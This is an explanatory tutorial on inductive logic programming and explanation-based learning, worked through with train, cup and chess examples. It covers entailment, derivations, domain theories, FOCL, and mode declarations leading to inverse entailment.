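# Deriving training examples from background knowledge with probabilistic first-order logic

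## What it means for a training example to follow from background knowledge

A machine-learning program learns a concept from training examples, which are statements about particular objects, each labeled true or false. Most such programs fit numbers to the examples, but a smaller family works with sentences of logic. For these, the programmer writes down *background knowledge*, the facts and rules about the subject that are available before learning starts. The program then adds rules until the true examples follow from the background knowledge and the added rules together, and the false ones do not. Each true example can then be derived in explicit steps, and the derivation can serve as a justification of the learned concept.

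The usual language for this is first-order logic, which has names for objects, words for their properties and relations, and a way to make claims about all objects at once. Probabilistic first-order logic adds numbers to express uncertainty about facts and rules that may be false. A toy problem with two trains can introduce most of the concepts.

### Statements and rules

A *constant* names one object or value, such as `train0`, `car0` or `red`. A *predicate* names a property of one thing, such as `eastbound`, or a relation between things, such as `has_car`, which relates two. An *atom* is a predicate with its arguments filled in, such as `has_car(train0, car0)`, which means "train 0 has car 0". A *variable* stands for any object. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020), an introduction to the field, follows the common convention that variables start with a capital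 letter and constants and predicates start with a lowercase letter.

Atoms combine into *clauses*, which have the form "head if body":

```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". The clause means that for every T and C, if C is a car of T and C is red, then T is eastbound. Since C occurs only in the body, this is equivalent to "a train is eastbound if it has at least one red car". A clause with no body is unconditional, and if it also has no variables, it is called a *fact*. Applying a rule to particular objects requires a *substitution*, which replaces each variable with a constant, using the same constant wherever that variable occurs.

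Most learning methods use a table with one row per example and one column per feature, but trains are hard to describe this way. One train may have two cars and another five, and the relevant property may be two relations away from the train itself. *Preprocessing in Inductive Logic Programming* (2021) gives a version of Ryszard Michalski's classic trains problem in which the solution is that a train is eastbound if it has a car with a rectangular load. A table could include this condition only if someone had already made a column for it. In first-order logic, the learner can build the condition from `has_car`, `has_load` and `rectangle`.

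### Entailment and derivation

A set of clauses is a *theory*. In everyday speech a statement "follows" from a theory in two senses, which logicians keep apart.

A theory *entails* a statement (written ⊨) if the statement is true in every situation where the theory is true. A situation is any way of making each atom true or false. For example, suppose a theory consists of `has_car(train0, car0)`, `car_color(car0, red)` and the red-car rule. The situations where this theory is true can differ in whether train 0 also has a blue car, or whether every train is eastbound. But train 0 is eastbound in all of them, because otherwise the rule would be false. The theory therefore entails `eastbound(train0)`.

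A *derivation*, or proof, is a finite sequence of lines that ends with the statement being proved. Each line is either a clause of the theory or the result of applying a fixed rule of inference to earlier lines. Checking a derivation only requires comparing symbols, not knowing about trains or surveying situations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence* presents the two ideas, which it calls model-theoretic and deductive-theoretic, as the major ways of making the common notion of consequence precise.

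Derivation and entailment could in principle differ, since a bad set of inference rules might allow derivations of things that the theory does not entail, or miss things that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* calls a system *sound* if no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion, and *complete* if every valid argument has a derivation. Muggleton's *Inductive Logic Programming* (1991) recounts that Gödel showed a small collection of sound inference rules to be complete for first-order logic, and that Robinson much later showed that a single rule, resolution, is enough. The programming language Prolog computes by applying resolution to clauses of the kind above.

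Completeness guarantees that every entailed statement has a derivation, but a search may never stop if the statement is not entailed. Cropper and Dumančić note that logic programs that can build new terms without limit are undecidable, meaning that no procedure can always determine whether a statement follows. Datalog, a more restricted language without such terms, is decidable. The train theory fits within Datalog, so a computer can always determine whether a statement follows from it.

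### The condition on a learned rule, and the smallest case

A learning problem of this kind has three given parts: the background knowledge B, the positive examples (statements with the label "true") and the negative examples (statements with the label "false"). The learner's output is a *hypothesis* H, the set of rules that it adds to B. The standard condition on H has two halves:

- B and H together entail every positive example (H is *complete*, in a sense that has nothing to do with the completeness of a logic);
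- B and H together entail no negative example (H is *consistent* with the negatives).

If B and H entail an example, H *covers* it.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate the condition with about the smallest problem that still has something to learn. It is a miniature of the tasks in *SLR* (2025), where the cars also differ in length, roof, wheels, windows and load. The background knowledge is four facts:

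```
has_car(train0, car0).     has_car(train1, car1).
car_color(car0, red).      car_color(car1, blue).
```

Train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west, so `eastbound(train0)` is the positive example and `eastbound(train1)` the negative one. B alone yields neither, since the word `eastbound` does not occur in it. Now let H be the red-car rule. The derivation of the positive example takes five lines:

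```
1. has_car(train0, car0).                          from B
2. car_color(car0, red).                           from B
3. eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C),
                   car_color(C, red).              from H
4. eastbound(train0) :- has_car(train0, car0),
                        car_color(car0, red).      from 3, with T = train0, C = car0
5. eastbound(train0).                              from 4, 1 and 2
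```

Prolog finds the same proof by working backward from the goal, `eastbound(train0)`. It matches the goal with the head of the rule and replaces it with the rule's body, which leaves two goals to prove, `has_car(train0, C)` and `car_color(C, red)`. Line 1 proves the first and sets C to `car0`. Line 2 proves the second, which is now `car_color(car0, red)`, and the proof is complete because no goals remain.

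The same search fails for the negative example. The goal `eastbound(train1)` leads to `has_car(train1, C)`, whose only match is `car1`, and then `car_color(car1, red)` matches nothing. A single situation also shows that B and H do not entail `eastbound(train1)`. If the four facts and `eastbound(train0)` are true and everything else is false, then B and H are both true but `eastbound(train1)` is false.

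This does not prove that train 1 is *not* eastbound, because no clause prevents car 1 from being red as well as blue, or a train from going east for some other reason. Logic programs usually make the *closed-world assumption*, which treats anything that cannot be derived from the theory as false. The label "eastbound" is therefore supported by a derivation, while "not eastbound" is supported by a failed search and the assumption that the theory omits nothing relevant.

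With more examples, the condition rules out more candidate rules. Cropper and Dumančić take four people, of whom only Alice is happy. Alice and Bob build lego for a living, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy lego. "Lego builders are happy" wrongly covers Bob, "people who enjoy lego are happy" wrongly covers Claire, and "estate agents are happy" fails to cover Alice. Of the six candidate rules they consider, only "lego builders who enjoy lego are happy" meets the condition. Real data contain errors, so there may be no rule that meets it, and most systems instead look for rules that cover many positive examples and few negative ones. The default score in Aleph, a widely used system, is the number of positives covered minus the number of negatives covered.

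However, more than one hypothesis always satisfies the condition, so Muggleton calls the problem under-constrained. In the two-train example, adding the fact `eastbound(train0)` as H satisfies both halves of the condition, but that fact can't be used to classify a third train. We need a criterion beyond entailment to favour the red-car rule.

### When the background knowledge suffices, when rules are missing, and when something is uncertain

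What a learner has to do depends on the state of B. Suppose first that the red-car rule had been in B from the start. The five lines would go through with nothing added, but the learner could still learn to recognise similar cases faster. The rules of chess, for example, settle in principle whether a given position loses the queen in two moves, but working this out afresh for every position is slow. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, define an explanation as a proof that an example satisfies the definition of the concept. Their method, a form of *explanation-based learning*, builds such a proof for one example and replaces the particular objects in it with variables. The resulting *generalised explanation* makes later cases of the same kind quick to recognise.

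More often, B lacks something the derivation needs. *Inductive Logic Programming: Theory and Methods* (Muggleton and De Raedt, 1994) builds this into the problem definition as a condition called prior necessity: B alone must not entail the positive examples. In the paper's family example, B has a rule that X is the grandfather of Y if X is the father of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. It also has the facts that Henry is Jane's father and that Jane is the mother of John and Alice. The positive examples are that Henry is the grandfather of John and of Alice. B can't derive them because it has no rule for `parent`, so it can't show that Jane is a parent of anyone. The missing rule is that X is a parent of Y if X is the mother of Y. This rule is about parents, although all the examples are about grandfathers, so a learner may have to fill a gap in the middle of a derivation. The search for such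 rules is called *inductive logic programming*.

B may also contain everything a derivation needs, but with some of it uncertain. Suppose a camera photographed car 0 in fog, so the fact that the car is red has a probability of only 0.9. The derivation of `eastbound(train0)` depends on that fact, so if everything else is certain, the conclusion also has probability 0.9. If the rule itself has a probability of only 0.8, independently of the colour, the derivation holds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Kimmig, De Raedt and Toivonen (2007), in *Probabilistic Explanation Based Learning*, compute the probability of a single derivation this way, by multiplying the probabilities of the clauses it uses. If a statement has several derivations, their probabilities cannot simply be added, because more than one can hold at once. The calculation is then done over *possible worlds*, each of which is a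 complete choice of which uncertain statements are true. In both cases, the example follows with some probability rather than with certainty. In practice, a learner often has to deal with both doubtful facts and missing rules.

### A short history

Around 1970 Gordon Plotkin worked out what it means to generalise from examples relative to background knowledge. Plotkin's Edinburgh thesis, *Automatic methods of inductive inference*, proves that without background knowledge any two clauses have a least general generalisation, roughly the most specific clause that covers both. With background knowledge, a finite least general generalisation need not exist, and Muggleton counts this negative result as Plotkin's main theoretical one. Mitchell and colleagues gave explanation-based learning a unifying account in 1986. In the journal's next issue, DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*,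 objected that the account did not capture certain aspects of the systems their own group was developing at Illinois. In 1991 Muggleton reported a general belief that it was too restrictive to admit only hypotheses derivable from background knowledge, since that knowledge is rarely complete. The same paper set out inductive logic programming as a research area under that name. Sato (1995), in *A Statistical Learning Method for Logic Programs with Distribution Semantics*, introduced probability by starting with a distribution over the facts and extending it through the rules to everything they yield. An ordinary logic program is the special case in which every fact has probability 1. Kimmig and colleagues returned to explanation-based learning in 2007 with a program that finds the most likely derivation of an example and generalises it. They used it to look for connections between genes and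 diseases such as Alzheimer's.

### What a derivation offers as a justification

The five-line derivation that train 0 is eastbound has three premises: the train has this car, the car is red, and trains with a red car go east. Someone who doubts the conclusion can accept, reject or investigate each premise separately. The remaining lines are steps that a machine can check. If a premise is false, this derivation does not support the conclusion, although another might. Facts that do not appear in the derivation, such as the number of wheels, play no part in the argument.

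The support depends on the premises, which do not all have the same status. The two facts come from B, but the rule was learned, and as Muggleton points out, a hypothesis does not generally follow from the background knowledge and the examples that prompted it. The learner adopted the red-car rule because it yields `eastbound(train0)`, so deriving that example cannot also count as new evidence for the rule. Muggleton and De Raedt therefore treat forming a hypothesis and justifying it as separate tasks. Explanation-based learning avoids this gap because its rules already follow from B, but their support then depends entirely on B being correct.

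"Justification" can also have a stricter meaning, which requires a reason for each inference step. Čyras, Badrinath and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Reasoning Explainability*, a survey of explanation in logic-based AI, recount that early expert systems printed the inference rules that had led to a decision. Critics found these traces inadequate, partly because they didn't explain why the individual steps were justified. The five lines are such a trace, and they give no reason why red cars should have anything to do with going east.

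A *statistical model*, by contrast, predicts from fitted numerical parameters. For example, a small logistic regression might count a train's red cars and blue cars, multiply the counts by 2 and −2, add the results to get a score s, and convert s into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Train 0 scores 2, which gives it a probability of about 0.88 of being eastbound. Train 1 scores −2, which gives it about 0.12. Anyone can check this arithmetic as mechanically as the derivation, but the 2 and the −2 are settings that fit the examples well in combination, and neither is a claim about trains that could be true or false by itself. Every feature can contribute a little to the score, whereas the derivation needed each of its three premises. A neural network has the same form on a larger scale, with many more parameters and with intermediate quantities that need not correspond to any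 predicate such as `red` or `has_car`.

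## Writing a domain theory and generalising the derivation of one example

When the background knowledge already contains every rule that a derivation needs, explanation-based learning can turn the derivation of one example into a new rule. Researchers in this area call the background knowledge a *domain theory*. The version that Mitchell and colleagues described in 1986, *explanation-based generalisation*, takes four inputs:

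- a concept, such as `cup`;
- facts about one positive example of the concept;
- a domain theory, whose rules lead from such facts to the concept;
- a list of *operational predicates*, which are basic enough for an explanation to end with.

The program then works in four steps:

1. It derives the statement that the example belongs to the concept.
2. It replaces the constants that come from the example with variables.
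3. It cuts off each branch of the derivation at the first operational predicate.
4. It reads off a new rule. The concept is the head, and the conditions at the ends of the branches are the body.

### The cup example

The standard illustration is a theory of what makes something a cup. Trinity College's *Explanation Based Learning (EBL)*, a set of course notes, has a version with five rules. With one misprint corrected, they are:

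```
cup(X)          :- liftable(X), holds_liquid(X).
holds_liquid(X) :- part(X, P), concave(P), points_up(P).
liftable(X)     :- light(X), part(X, handle).
light(X)        :- small(X).
light(X)        :- made_of(X, feathers).
```

The training example is `cup(obj1)`, and eight facts describe the object:

```
small(obj1).            part(obj1, handle).
part(obj1, bowl).       part(obj1, bottom).
concave(bowl).          points_up(bowl).
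color(obj1, red).       owns(bob, obj1).
```

The first step is to derive `cup(obj1)`. In the tree below, each statement follows by one rule from the statements indented directly under it, and the statements with nothing under them are facts about the example:

```
cup(obj1)
    liftable(obj1)
        light(obj1)
            small(obj1)
        part(obj1, handle)
    holds_liquid(obj1)
        part(obj1, bowl)
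        concave(bowl)
        points_up(bowl)
```

Next, the program replaces `obj1` with X and `bowl` with P, because those two names come from the example. It keeps `handle`, which comes from the rule for `liftable`. If the operational predicates are `small`, `made_of`, `part`, `concave` and `points_up`, every branch already ends at one of them, so there is nothing to cut off. The new rule is:

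```
cup(X) :- small(X), part(X, handle),
          part(X, P), concave(P), points_up(P).
```

The derivation uses only five of the eight facts. It does not use Bob's ownership, the colour red or the part called `bottom`, so these do not appear in the rule. Replacing `obj1` with the name of any other object that meets the five conditions, and `bowl` with the name of that object's concave part, gives a derivation that the object is a cup. The domain theory therefore entails the new rule.

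A learner without a domain theory could not draw this conclusion from one example. After seeing one small red cup, it would have no more reason to ignore the colour than the size, and would need to see a cup of another colour.

The new rule is a sufficient but not necessary condition for being a cup. A large cup made of feathers also counts as a cup under this theory, through the second rule for `light`. That cup has a different derivation, so the program would need a second example to learn a rule for it.

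Replacing constants with variables takes more care than the example suggests, because the same constant can appear in two places by coincidence. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) uses a larger cup theory in which the sides and the bottom must both be of non-porous material. Its first cup is plastic throughout. Replacing `plastic` with a single variable would produce a rule that covers only cups whose sides and bottom are the same material, although the theory doesn't require this. Programs avoid this mistake by rebuilding the derivation from the rules alone, using the same variable in two places only where a rule requires the two to be equal.

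### Choosing the operational predicates

The choice of operational predicates determines how general the new rule is. Suppose the list also included `light`, perhaps because a robot can weigh objects. The derivation would then end one step earlier:

```
cup(X) :- light(X), part(X, handle),
          part(X, P), concave(P), points_up(P).
```

This rule also covers feather cups, but a program without scales would have to try the two rules for `light` each time it applied the new rule. If `liftable` and `holds_liquid` were operational too, the result would be the first rule of the domain theory, and the program would have gained nothing.

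Drawing the line lower has the opposite effect. Suppose the theory defined a small object as one under 10 centimetres tall or under 10 centimetres wide, and only the measurements were operational. The new rule would then contain whichever measurement the derivation used. A program could check the rule quickly, but the rule would miss objects that meet only the other condition.

Segre (1987), in *On the Operationality/Generality Trade-Off in Explanation-Based Learning*, used performance measurements from ARMS, a "learning apprentice" system, to illustrate both sides of this trade-off. Braverman and Russell (1988), in *Boundaries of Operationality*, considered finding the right level the central task of every explanation-based system and gave algorithms for it under several assumptions.

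The choice also matters for justification. An explanation that ends with `light(obj1)` gives no reason to believe that the object is light, so it can only convince someone who already believes it.

### Does the learner gain any knowledge?

The cup rule follows from the domain theory, which raises the question of what the program has learned. Dietterich (1986), in *Learning at the Knowledge Level*, analysed this question using Allen Newell's proposal to describe a computer system by its goals and knowledge, ignoring how it stores or computes anything. At this "knowledge level", a system knows everything that its facts and rules entail. Dietterich counted a system as learning at this level only if its new knowledge settles every question that the old knowledge settled, and at least one more.

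By this standard, a program that derives the cup rule learns nothing. Dietterich's example was LEX2, a symbolic integration program that analyses the problems it has solved to work out when each integration step is useful. LEX2 gets faster with practice, but it could have solved the same problems from the beginning, given enough time. Dietterich called this kind of improvement *symbol-level learning*.

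The same paper gives chess as a case where this conclusion is hard to accept. At the knowledge level, anyone who knows the rules "knows" the best move in every position, so a grandmaster who has studied for years would have learned nothing since the first lesson. Dietterich found this unsatisfying and suggested dividing the grandmaster into two systems, one that has the rules and could in principle search through every continuation, and one that stores patterns for recognising good and bad positions. The second system's knowledge does grow.

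Explanation-based generalisation adds to a store of the second kind. A domain theory may have an enormous number of consequences, most of which will never be useful. An example identifies one that has come up in practice, and generalising the example's derivation compiles that consequence into a form that is quick to test.

Adding nothing new makes a rule easier to justify. Dietterich contrasted these programs with inductive ones, which take "unjustified inductive leaps". The cup rule involves no such leap. For an example of one, suppose a small red square and a big black circle are pretty, and a small black circle is not. The inductive program AQ11 could conclude that all big or red things are pretty. But "all big or square things are pretty" fits the three examples equally well, and AQ11 chooses between such rules by their form, not by any knowledge of what makes things pretty.

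Later work showed that explanation-based learning could also help a system learn new knowledge. Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990) argued that the technique works with many types of domain theory. In Soar, a general problem-solving architecture, they built a system that memorises new facts and extended it to induction from several examples.

### Learning a narrower concept from several examples

A simpler way to get new knowledge from a derivation is to treat the generalised explanation as the definition of a narrower concept. Flann and Dietterich found this in several existing systems. One of them, OCCAM, had a theory of coercion and received a story in which one country threatens to stop selling an essential product to another. OCCAM derived that the threat was coercion, generalised the derivation, and took the result as the definition of an economic sanction. The theory supports the claim that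 the story is a case of coercion, but not that all economic sanctions, and nothing else, fit the generalised explanation.

Flann and Dietterich compared three methods for learning such narrower concepts:

- *Explanation-based generalisation* (EBG) uses one example, as above.
- *Multiple-example EBG* (mEBG) derives several examples and generalises only the part of the derivation that they share. If one cup is graspable because of its handle and another because it is a small insulated cylinder, the new rule just requires that the cup be graspable.
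- *Induction over explanations* (IOE) starts from the mEBG rule and looks at which constants each example put in place of the variables. If a variable had the same value in every example, IOE adds that value to the rule. If two variables were equal to each other in every example, IOE adds that they must be equal.

For example, IOE uses an all-plastic cup and an all-china cup to learn a rule for cups made of a single material. With the cup theory, EBG can produce only two definitions and mEBG only three, while IOE can produce 58.

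The main experiment used five chess concepts. In the most general, "check with bad exchange", a piece checks the king, the king has to move, and the attacking side then captures another piece. In a "general king fork", the same piece gives the check and makes the capture. In a knight fork that piece is a knight, and in a sliding fork it is a piece that can move through several squares, such as a rook. A skewer is a fork in which the captured piece was standing behind the king.

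The domain theory defined only the most general concept, and the learners had to find the other four from positive examples. Flann and Dietterich ran every experiment with two encodings of the rules of chess, one that Flann had written and one that Russell had written in 1985 as a programming exercise. EBG had 20 trials per concept, each with one random example. The other two methods received 50 random examples of each concept.

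| Concept | Learned by mEBG, Flann's theory | Learned by mEBG, Russell's theory | Learned by IOE, either theory | Examples IOE needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | Bad exchange, one-step moves only | Bad exchange, knights only | Correct | 8 |
| Skewer | Bad exchange | Bad exchange, sliding pieces only | Correct | 9 |
| Sliding fork | Bad exchange | Bad exchange, sliding pieces only | Correct | 14 |
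| General king fork | Bad exchange | Bad exchange | Correct | 35 |
| Check with bad exchange | Correct | Correct | Correct | 38 |

The last column gives the number of examples IOE needed for a 99% chance of learning exactly the right definition. An improved version of EBG learned "check with bad exchange" whichever concept the example came from. For that concept it needed one example, while mEBG needed 25 with Flann's theory and 37 with Russell's.

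EBG and mEBG failed on the other four concepts because they could not express them. The rules of chess do not require the piece that gives check to be the piece that captures, so no derivation contains that condition, and more examples would not have helped. An engineer could add a special rule to the domain theory, but would have to know the concept before the program learned it. The experiment therefore mostly tests which definitions each method can produce. IOE's success is still notable because it used Russell's theory, which predates both the method and the learning problem.

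IOE has to see enough examples to rule out coincidences. Flann and Dietterich modelled this with k independent variables that each take d equally likely values. The chance that m examples still agree by accident on at least one variable is

1 − (1 − (1/d)^(m−1))^k.

If ten variables each take eight equally likely values, the chance that at least one has the same value in every example is about 15% after three examples and 2% after four. Induction over explanations (IOE) needs more examples when the values are unevenly distributed. For example, only one in ten general king forks involves a knight, and IOE wrongly restricts the concept to sliding pieces until the examples include one.

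Even so, the domain theory greatly reduced the number of examples needed. ID3, a program that learns decision trees from features, needed 3,327 examples to classify knight forks with 90% accuracy. After five examples, IOE had a 90% chance of having learned a definition with no errors.

The resulting definitions are supported partly by deduction and partly by the examples. The rules of chess entail that any position fitting the definition of a knight fork is a check with a bad exchange. The definition also requires that the same piece gives check and captures, but only because every example satisfied this condition.

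### How a domain theory can fail

Chess is unusual in having a short, complete set of rules. Theories of most other subjects have gaps and mistakes, which show up in different ways.

If the theory lacks a rule, some positive examples have no derivation. A paper cup without a handle is a cup, but the five-rule theory can't show that it is liftable. The search fails at the condition `part(X, handle)`, which helps locate the gap. Flann and Dietterich's larger theory adds a second rule that makes a small cylinder of insulating material graspable without a handle. *Augmenting Domain Theory for Explanation-Based Generalization* (Ali, 1989) described a system that learns some missing rules. It could add an alternative way of satisfying a concept, but it could not invent an intermediate concept or restore a condition missing from an existing rule. Inductive logic programming later made the search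 for missing rules its main task.

If a rule is false or too general, the theory can be used to derive false statements. A small saucepan has a handle and a concave part that points up, so the five-rule theory entails that it is a cup. Positive examples of cups will never reveal this error, so someone has to present a saucepan labelled as a negative example. If all the facts about the saucepan are true, at least one of the rules used in the derivation must be false. Here it is probably the first rule, since being liftable and holding liquid is not enough to make something a cup.

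The misprint in the course notes is another error of this kind. The rule for `liftable` has `part(Y, handle)` instead of `part(X, handle)`, so any light object is liftable as long as some object has a handle. The derivation for `obj1` still succeeds because `obj1` has a handle, so testing the rule on the training example doesn't expose the error.

An example can also have several derivations. In Flann and Dietterich's theory, a small plastic cylinder with a handle is graspable for two reasons, and a learner could generalise either one. This is harmless unless one of the rules is false, in which case one derivation may lead to a good rule and the other to a rule that covers negative examples. *The Utility of Knowledge in Inductive Learning* (Pazzani and Kibler, 1992) describes William Cohen's solution, a system called A-EBL. It generalises all derivations of all positive examples, then picks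 a set of the resulting rules that covers every positive example and no negative one. If the rules have probabilities, a learner can instead prefer the most probable derivation.

Finally, a theory can be complete and correct but impossible to use. The rules of chess determine which first moves are best, but a program would have to examine far too many games to derive them. Flann and Dietterich avoided this problem by choosing concepts that depend on only the next two moves, one by each player. Other theories cause endless searches even on small problems. For example, Prolog may forever apply the rule "X is heavier than Y if X is heavier than some Z and Z is heavier than Y" to its own first condition. Programmers can rewrite such a rule or limit the depth of the search, but a limit may cause the program to miss a derivation.

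### Combining a faulty theory with induction

Most of these repairs require someone to find the fault first. Pazzani and Kibler's program FOCL can learn from a theory that is both incorrect and incomplete without locating the errors. It extends Ross Quinlan's inductive learner FOIL, which adds conditions to a rule one at a time until the rule covers no negative examples, then starts another rule for the positive examples still uncovered. FOCL does the same, but it can also get conditions by taking a rule from the domain theory and expanding it into operational predicates.

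FOCL scores candidates from both sources with the same formula, FOIL's information gain:

gain = t × (log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀)))

In the simplest case, the rule covers p₀ positive and n₀ negative examples before a condition is added, and p₁ positive and n₁ negative examples afterwards, while t is the number of positive examples it still covers. Suppose a rule covers ten positives and ten negatives, and a new condition leaves eight positives and two negatives. The gain is 8 × (log₂ 0.8 − log₂ 0.5), or about 5.4. Conditions suggested by a bad part of the theory usually score poorly, and FOCL then uses induction instead.

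Pazzani and Kibler tested FOCL on chess positions with a white king, a white rook and a black king. The concept to be learned was "illegal", which in these positions means that a king is in check when it is White's turn, or that two pieces are on the same square. They put four errors into a correct domain theory by deleting a rule, adding a false rule, deleting a condition and adding an unnecessary one. In the damaged theory, for example, rooks attacked only along files, and kings could also attack like knights. This theory classified 76.2% of positions correctly, but FOCL still learned a completely correct definition.

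The damaged theory also shortened the search. FOCL tested 705 candidate conditions with it, 1,296 without any theory and 72 with a correct one. But more knowledge did not always help. When FOCL had the correct rules about attacks and shared squares, but no initial definition of "illegal" in terms of them, it tested 3,063 candidates, because the extra predicates only added to the possibilities it had to consider.

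In another experiment, Pazzani and Kibler varied the number of training examples from 10 to 300, with 20 trials at each size. FOCL learned more accurate definitions with the damaged theory than with no theory. But the theory's errors were easy to correct by adding or removing a few conditions or rules.

A different kind of error made the results worse. Pazzani and Kibler replaced the predicate for equality with one that held for the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4) and, wrongly, (7, 8), and introduced similar errors into two other basic predicates. The theory was still 78% correct, slightly better than the earlier one, but FOCL did worse with it than with no theory. The false predicate split the positive examples into arbitrary groups, and FOCL had to learn the same correct condition separately for each group, with fewer examples to learn from. A theory's accuracy is therefore a poor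 guide to its usefulness, which also depends on whether the learner can correct the errors with the predicates it has.

FOCL's rules are harder to justify than the cup rule because a single rule can combine conditions from the domain theory with conditions found by induction. Even the conditions from the theory may rest on a false rule that happened to score well. A derivation that uses the finished rules does not show where each condition came from, so a reader who wants to know why a condition is there needs a record of how FOCL learned the rule.

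### The cost of too many rules, and what became of the approach

Learned rules can slow a program down even if all of them are true, because the program has to check whether each one applies. Suppose a rule takes 1 millisecond to check and saves 100 milliseconds whenever it applies. If the program checks it 1,000 times and it applies 5 times, the program spends 1,000 milliseconds to save 500. Researchers called this the *utility problem*. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) addressed it in PRODIGY, a problem-solving program that used explanation-based learning to guide its own search. PRODIGY was selective about what it learned, and it used practice problems to estimate how long a rule took to check, how often it applied and how much time it saved.

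Even so, Oren Etzioni, a co-author of that paper, reported in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) that explanation-based learning fails to speed up problem solving in some domains. According to his theory, PRODIGY's success depended on finding non-recursive explanations, which do not use a rule inside itself. The theory also predicted that STATIC, a program that analyses a domain's definition without training examples, could match PRODIGY's learning in some cases. This weakens the reply to Dietterich's objection, because if STATIC can match PRODIGY, examples are not needed in those cases to select which consequences to compile.

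Most of this research was done between 1986 and 1992, on small domains and the computers of the time. Its figures for examples and search steps are useful for comparing the methods, but are a poor guide to the performance of current systems. The approach did not remain a large separate field. Its compiling step closely resembles partial evaluation, a technique for speeding up programs when part of their input is known in advance. Researchers who wanted to learn new knowledge turned to hybrids such as FOCL and to inductive logic programming. In 2007, Kimmig and colleagues revived the generalisation of a single derivation, using a probabilistic program.

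## Learning the rules that the background knowledge lacks

Explanation-based learning needs a theory from which the examples already follow, while inductive logic programming is for cases where they don't. In the two-train problem, the background knowledge B records that train 0 has a red car and train 1 a blue one, but it has no rule about which trains go east. The learner searches for the missing rules, called the hypothesis H, in a *hypothesis space*, which is the set of all rule sets it may consider.

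Whoever sets up the problem makes several choices before the search starts, and these can matter as much as the search itself.

### Choices made before the search

The most important choice is the *language bias*, which limits the predicates and rule shapes that H may use. Without any limits, the hypothesis space is infinite, and it is large even for toy problems. Cropper and Morel (2020), in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, give an upper bound on the number of possible rules:

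h × v^a × [C(b × v^a, 1) + C(b × v^a, 2) + … + C(b × v^a, m)]

Here h is the number of predicates allowed in the head, b the number allowed in the body, a the largest number of arguments a predicate takes, v the number of variables and m the largest number of atoms in a body. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. Suppose the head must be `eastbound`, the body may use `has_car`, `red` and `blue`, and a rule may have three variables and three body atoms. The bound is then 29,727 rules, which combine into about 442 million hypotheses of one or two rules. Most of these are nonsense, such as rules about red trains, and a good language bias excludes them.

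The most popular kind of language bias is a set of *mode declarations*. For the trains, they could be:

```
modeh(1, eastbound(+train)).
modeb(*, has_car(+train, -car)).
modeb(1, car_color(+car, #color)).
```

The `modeh` line describes the head of a rule, and the `modeb` lines describe atoms in its body. A plus sign marks an argument whose variable must already occur in the rule, a minus sign marks one that may introduce a new variable, and `#` marks a constant such as `red`. The number limits how often a rule may use the declaration, and an asterisk means no limit. These declarations exclude `eastbound(T) :- car_color(C, red)`, because nothing in that rule connects the car to the train.

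A stricter alternative is a *metarule*, which fixes the whole shape of a rule and leaves only the predicates open. The metarule `P(A,B) :- Q(A,C), R(C,B)`, for example, can become "A is a grandparent of B if A is a parent of some C and C is a parent of B". It can't become the red-car rule, because that rule's head has only one argument. According to Cropper and Dumančić, a weak bias makes the search intractable and a strong one may exclude every good hypothesis, and this trade-off is one of the main obstacles to wider use of inductive logic programming. The bias also affects how much a finished derivation proves, because the derivation alone doesn't show which rival rules the bias excluded.

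Another choice is whether to treat unstated facts as false. FOIL, the learner that Pazzani and Kibler extended, usually gets its negative examples this way. In *Induction of Logic Programs*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones illustrate this with three elements and seven lists, where FOIL has to learn which elements belong to which lists. The user supplies the ten pairs in which the element belongs to the list, and FOIL takes the other 11 pairs as negative examples.

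The closed-world assumption works well if the list of positive examples is complete, but otherwise it can make the learner reject a good rule. In an example from Muggleton and De Raedt, B contains the facts that Tweety and Oliver are birds, and the only positive example is that Tweety flies. If nobody knows whether Oliver flies, "all birds fly" is an acceptable hypothesis, and it predicts that Oliver does. Under the closed-world assumption, "Oliver flies" becomes a negative example, which contradicts the hypothesis.

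Finally, an example can be a single fact or a whole description. *Learning from entailment* uses single facts, such as `eastbound(train0)`, with the entailment condition described so far. In *learning from interpretations*, each example is a set of facts that completely describes one situation, and H covers it if the situation breaks none of the rules in B and H. In one positive example from Cropper and Dumančić, the carriers of a genetic condition are Alan, Ann and their child Betsy. In the negative example, the carriers are Henry and Beth, but not their child Bill. The rule "a child of two carriers is a carrier" holds only in the positive example, so it separates the two. Because these descriptions must be complete, learning from entailment is more practical when much is unknown, and it is by far the more common setting.

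### Inverse entailment

Muggleton introduced *inverse entailment* in 1995 with a system called Progol, and the Aleph system also uses it. The method starts from one positive example, e. If the background knowledge B and a hypothesis H entail e, then B and the denial of e entail the denial of H. B and e are given, so the learner can deduce what follows from B and the denial of e. The denial of H must be among these consequences, which limits what H can be.

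For train 0, the denial of the example is "train 0 is not eastbound". Together with B, it entails itself and the four facts in B. Joining these five statements with "and" and denying the result gives a clause:

```
eastbound(train0) :- has_car(train0, car0), car_color(car0, red),
                     car_color(car1, blue), has_car(train1, car1).
```

This is the most specific clause that covers the example, since its body contains everything that B entails. The mode declarations then trim it. Starting from `train0`, they allow a step to `car0` and from there to `red`, but no step to train 1, so the last two conditions disappear. The learner replaces `train0` and `car0` with variables and keeps `red`, because the declarations ask for a constant there. The result is the *bottom clause*:

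```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

Aleph then looks for the best generalisation of the bottom clause. It starts with an empty body and adds conditions from the bottom clause, scoring each candidate by the positives it covers minus the negatives it covers. The two trains leave only three candidates:

| Candidate | Positives covered | Negatives covered | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
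| `eastbound(T).` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C).` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).` | 1 | 0 | 1 |

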